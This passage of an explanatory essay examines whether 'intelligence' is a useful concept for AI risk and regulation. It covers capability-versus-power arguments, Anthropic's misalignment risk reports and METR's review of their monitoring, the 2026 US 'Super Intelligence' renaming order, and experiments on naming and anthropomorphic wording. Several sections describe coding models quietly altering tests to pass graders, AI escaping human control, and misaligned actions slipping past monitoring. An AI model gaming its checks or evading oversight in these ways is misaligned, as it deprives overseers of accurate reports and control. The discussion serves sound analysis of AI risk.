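The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would drop the word for a different reason from McDermott's. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object to picturing AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters for AI's effects. Modern people have almost the same brains as people who lived before farming, but better tools and knowledge give them far more power.

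In this version of the argument, AI systems first become more capable and then gain enough power to escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, so they would try to prevent the second stage by limiting what systems can access and keeping people in charge of important decisions. Bostrom's followers mostly doubt that anyone could withhold power from a very capable system, and therefore concentrate on giving it the right goals.

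The proposal makes the dispute more concrete. A hospital can list which records an agent can read and which drugs it can order without a doctor's approval, but can't measure its intelligence. The proposal's weakness is that capability and power aren't fully separate. An agent that is persuasive enough may get the doctor's approval every time, and one that is good enough at hacking doesn't need it. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to give useful agents more access.

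In their 2026 essay with Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect rapid progress, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may discover drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what people intend, as one defence among several. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover.

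Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously. He fears that models are learning to game their grading, because training rewards them for high scores, not for actually helping people. This concern has little to do with how intelligent machines are.

Suppose a coding model can either repair a fault, which passes an automatic grader 60% of the time, or quietly alter the test, which passes 95% of the time. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, training will make the model alter the test more often, even if nobody wants this and the model doesn't understand what it is doing. A better grader would catch that trick but would still reward any trick it missed. This is a stronger basis for concern than orthogonality alone, because it concerns which behaviour training tends to produce, not just which goals are possible.

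The step from gaming tests to taking over needs further evidence about what such models could do outside training and whether people would notice in time. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that people often treat as one: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then rapidly transform the world. Each is a claim about both the direction of change and its speed. Kapoor's group accepts much of the direction but expects society to change more slowly. However, requirements that slow change, such as clinical trials, offer little reassurance if a machine can do harm without approval.

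### How a company words a safety claim

Companies that make formal claims about this danger now mostly do so without using the concept of intelligence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Their conclusion is about what the models might do and what might follow.

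Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the claim into parts. It holds that

- the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, presumably meaning the ability to act without being detected;
- the expected harm from known misalignment is low;
- severe misalignment that is unknown and affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely;
- safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

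*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the 186-page document treats misalignment as one of three threats, alongside automated research and chemical and biological weapons. An outsider could challenge the claim about safeguards, without first deciding whether the model is intelligent, by showing that a model can do something harmful that the monitoring does not detect.

In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the misalignment claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods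 would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason a risk estimate is low can matter more than the estimate itself, because a risk that is low only because a model's capabilities are limited can rise with the next release. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, a 2% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If a more capable successor raises the 2% to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%.

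The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's document, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and they didn't change their conclusions. Cotra (2026) complains more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Replacing "intelligent" with "misaligned" and "capable" helps outsiders ask better questions, but they still need measurements to answer them.

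### If intelligence is a myth

Schlinger's argument, if it succeeds, shows that no inner thing called intelligence causes clever behaviour, but none of the five steps about G0034 refers to such a thing. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without any intelligence, and a program that copies itself across computer networks can do damage whether or not anything in it understands networks. We therefore can't conclude that AI isn't dangerous just because the word "intelligent" doesn't really apply to it.

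Larson's claim is more relevant to the danger because it concerns what machines will be able to do. If AI is not on a path to general intelligence, Good's machine is not coming soon. But a system could do enormous harm without being general. A system that was superhuman at finding flaws in software but couldn't assemble a model car would fail Metaculus's test for general AI, yet it could still shut down a power grid.

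Denying that intelligence is a single thing undermines some arguments for alarm. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that the system that produced it could outwit a government, and a forecaster who infers this from "superhuman intelligence" has assumed that one ability brings the others with it. The same denial undermines Müller and Cannon's hope that a machine able to outthink us would also come to see that its goals were bad, because it leaves no reason to expect moral insight to come with skill at planning and research.

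## The US order to call AI "Super Intelligence", and what such names do to readers

In September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the US government's official name for every kind of AI, from theorem-proving models to spam filters. The legal definition of AI stayed the same. Critics of the word "intelligence" expect a name like this to mislead people. Experiments on names and wording suggest that a name can change people's impression of a system, but the change is often small and sometimes unflattering.

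### The order of 29 September

Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the change to July 2025, when Trump complained that AI was not artificial but "pure genius". Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" that December and polled followers on several names in September 2026. He then chose a different one, "Super Intelligence", and announced it to the United Nations on 22 September. A week later, the White House issued the executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, the executive branch must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" and "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

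The order applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), which put the deadline on 28 November (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026).

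Until Congress changes the law, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. The law describes artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A junk-mail filter that has learned from examples appears to fit this description, since it predicts whether a message is junk and decides where to put it. If so, the filter is officially a Super Intelligence, although nobody thinks it surpasses people in nearly all intellectual tasks.

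*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's main reason for the new name, which is that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" was new. This is historically doubtful, because McCarthy and colleagues conjectured in 1955 that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and Good described an ultraintelligent machine ten years later. The reason also rests on what the most advanced systems can do, but the name applies to all AI systems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by one system is no evidence that the software in a benefits office works well.

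Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reports Trump's objection that "artificial" makes the technology sound like a hoax. The word can mean fake, as in "artificial flowers", but it can also mean made by people, as in "artificial light", which is real light. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, complains that our language already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice. The new name makes this worse by dropping "artificial", which reminds readers that somebody built the system and can answer for it.

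Lawler sees the change as part of an effort to counter a public backlash against AI and data centres. A YouGov poll in the week of the order found that 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI, but some AI companies told Lawler they didn't expect the name to catch on outside dealings with the government. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

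In early December Giella found both names on federal websites. The Department of Energy had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their descriptions. A more serious problem is that "superintelligence" already had a meaning. That same week Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and readers who applied the order's definition would think his ban covered junk-mail filters. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would keep the term for frontier language models at or near the level it usually implies.

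### Regulating AI without defining intelligence

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system without mentioning intelligence. It describes a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after release and, for a given objective, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The word "infers" is meant to exclude programs that only follow rules people wrote. A junk-mail filter that learned from thousands of examples would count, but one that blocks a typed list of addresses would not. The American definition is similar on this point, as it describes AI systems that automatically turn their inputs into models and use "model inference" to work out options.

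"Infers" sounds like a mental word, but it passes McDermott's test because an engineer can explain how the filter got its rule without using the word. Lawyers will still argue over borderline programs, but a regulator can apply the definition, and the rules that depend on it, without deciding whether anything is intelligent. Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for. It bans certain kinds of social scoring and sets strict requirements for software that screens job applicants. It also has extra rules for the most capable general models, and presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

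Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the term "AI" describes very little. Speakers use it for methods, models, products, data centres and machines that don't exist, there are no agreed conditions for what qualifies, and the things it covers may have no common nature. The paper concludes that if "AI" does not pick out a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern it will necessarily fail. This goes too far, because laws can govern dissimilar things by specifying what each rule covers. Traffic law does this for bicycles and lorries, which have little in common as machines.

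Their other claim is more plausible. They call "AI" a thick concept, a philosopher's term for a word such as "cruel" or "brave" that both describes and evaluates. Calling a product AI can lend it prestige, or suggest that it acts on its own, even if the speaker conveys almost nothing about how it works. They worry that people who protest against "AI" may also reify it, reinforcing the picture of a single powerful agent and so helping the companies that profit from that picture. It would take experiments to show whether the word affects people in this way.

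### The same system under different names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run before ChatGPT existed. In the first, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", and rated what it referred to on six properties. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the choice of term accounts for. Chance alone would produce about 2%.

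| Property | Share of variation due to the term |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% |
| Tangibility | 36% |
| Competence | 18% |
| Human-likeness | 14% |
| Controllability | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

Participants credited "artificial intelligence" with more human-like characteristics than most of the other terms, and with more competence than "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model". But they saw only the term, with no description of a system, so these differences aren't necessarily mistakes. For example, someone who finds computers more familiar than AI is probably describing their experience accurately.

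The same people then rated whether the system could do 13 tasks better or worse than a human, on a scale from 1 to 5. This time the term made no significant difference. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points, compared with 1.73 points between identifying faces and diagnosing mental illness. People apparently paid more attention to the task than to the name. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have hidden an effect by leading participants to treat every term as simply "not a human".

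The second experiment, which came closer to real decisions, had 622 participants read about a worker and a decision-maker, either a human manager or a system with one of six names. The decision-maker either assigned the worker to check a machine in a factory or evaluated his performance from recordings of his phone calls. Overall, participants thought the decision was fairer when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made it than when "artificial intelligence" did. They also trusted those two, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". The name had no effect on their answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just.

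"AI" seems to carry an evaluation, but not always the prestige that Luccioni and LaCroix have in mind. The name made a system sound more competent than some other names did, but also less trustworthy as a judge of someone's work. A name's effect also depended on the job. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six names for evaluating phone calls and the worst for assigning repairs.

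Langer and colleagues also warn that a researcher's choice of term can change a study's conclusion. Min Kyung Lee had earlier found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager who assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four names people trusted it significantly less than the manager. One of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so terminology can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. With only about 45 people in each group, some of the differences between names may be due to chance.

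### Human-like wording

Critics also object to verbs such as "think", "know" and "decide". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, cite several studies of collected texts that found such language throughout AI research, news coverage and public descriptions of the systems. Those studies do not show whether readers believe it, so Hou and colleagues tested its effect on readers, with 815 usable responses collected in the United States between January and May 2026.

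Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. Hou and colleagues prepared two versions of each set of articles. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

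The wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are if there is one. This matters because a non-significant result alone could come from a study too small to detect an effect. Their data favoured no effect, or at most a small one. Another 97 of the 815 participants read articles warning of catastrophe from AI, and their views changed substantially. They also began to describe AI in more human terms. One session of reading can therefore change people's opinions, but the change came from the content of the articles.

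Two earlier experiments that Hou and colleagues cite, by Inie and colleagues and by Dorsch and Deroy, also found no overall effect of such language on judgments of AI products. But Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects might build up over years of exposure. They also surveyed people about society and risk, without asking directly whether a language model understands or feels anything. They therefore did not directly test the third inference, from an ability to a mind, which words like "think" seem most likely to encourage.

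Presenting a system in a particular role may have a larger effect than changing a few verbs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that such a role can affect beliefs about machine minds. This is plausible because we expect companions, unlike search tools, to care about us.

The way a system talks has a clearer effect. In *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism* (Li, Luximon and Zhang, 2023), 103 people watched videos of a patient consulting a medical chatbot. Their conscious ratings of its human-likeness averaged 4.83 when it used human-like language, such as greetings, thanks and small talk, and 3.76 when it used machine-like language. Giving it the most human-like appearance instead of the least raised the rating about half as much, from 4.04 to 4.57. Every participant saw all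 the versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Participants who found the chatbot likeable and socially present also tended to trust it more.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 270 American Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Those who saw three recognised that it could do more, but the extra functions had no reliable effect on the other five outcomes. People who thought the assistant could do more tended to rate it as more intelligent, and those who did so tended to trust it more and see it as more human-like. They may have been inferring a mind from performance, but they gave all these answers at the same time, so a generally favourable attitude to AI could explain all the correlations.

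### Whether a better word corrects the belief

If human-like wording barely changes beliefs, editing out words like "thinks" and "knows" will not do much to correct public misunderstanding. Hou and colleagues' edits are still useful for another reason. One of their texts describes recommendation systems as "strongly influencing" what people buy, and the edited version explains that companies use the systems to do this. The edited version is better, even if it changes no reader's opinion, because it tells readers who is responsible.

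Avoiding mental words can also lead people to underestimate what a system does. Suppose a coding agent alters a failing test instead of fixing the fault it exposed. If an engineer reports that the agent "tried to make the test pass", her colleagues will suspect that it may find another way once they lock the test file. If she reports only that "the program made an incorrect edit", they may treat it as an isolated error. "Tried" is the better description if the agent does keep finding other ways, and her colleagues can check that without deciding whether it wants anything. But readers do not seem to react strongly to the choice of verb, so the engineer would do best to say plainly that locking the file may not be enough.

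None of these experiments used the term "Super Intelligence" (SI), and Langer and colleagues' results make its effect hard to predict. The name might make a system sound more competent, or make people trust the system less with decisions about their lives. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers a letter that mistakenly refuses a benefit, changing only whether it attributes the decision to "SI", "AI" or "eligibility software". If fewer people challenged the mistake when the letter mentioned SI, agencies would have a good reason to leave the name out.
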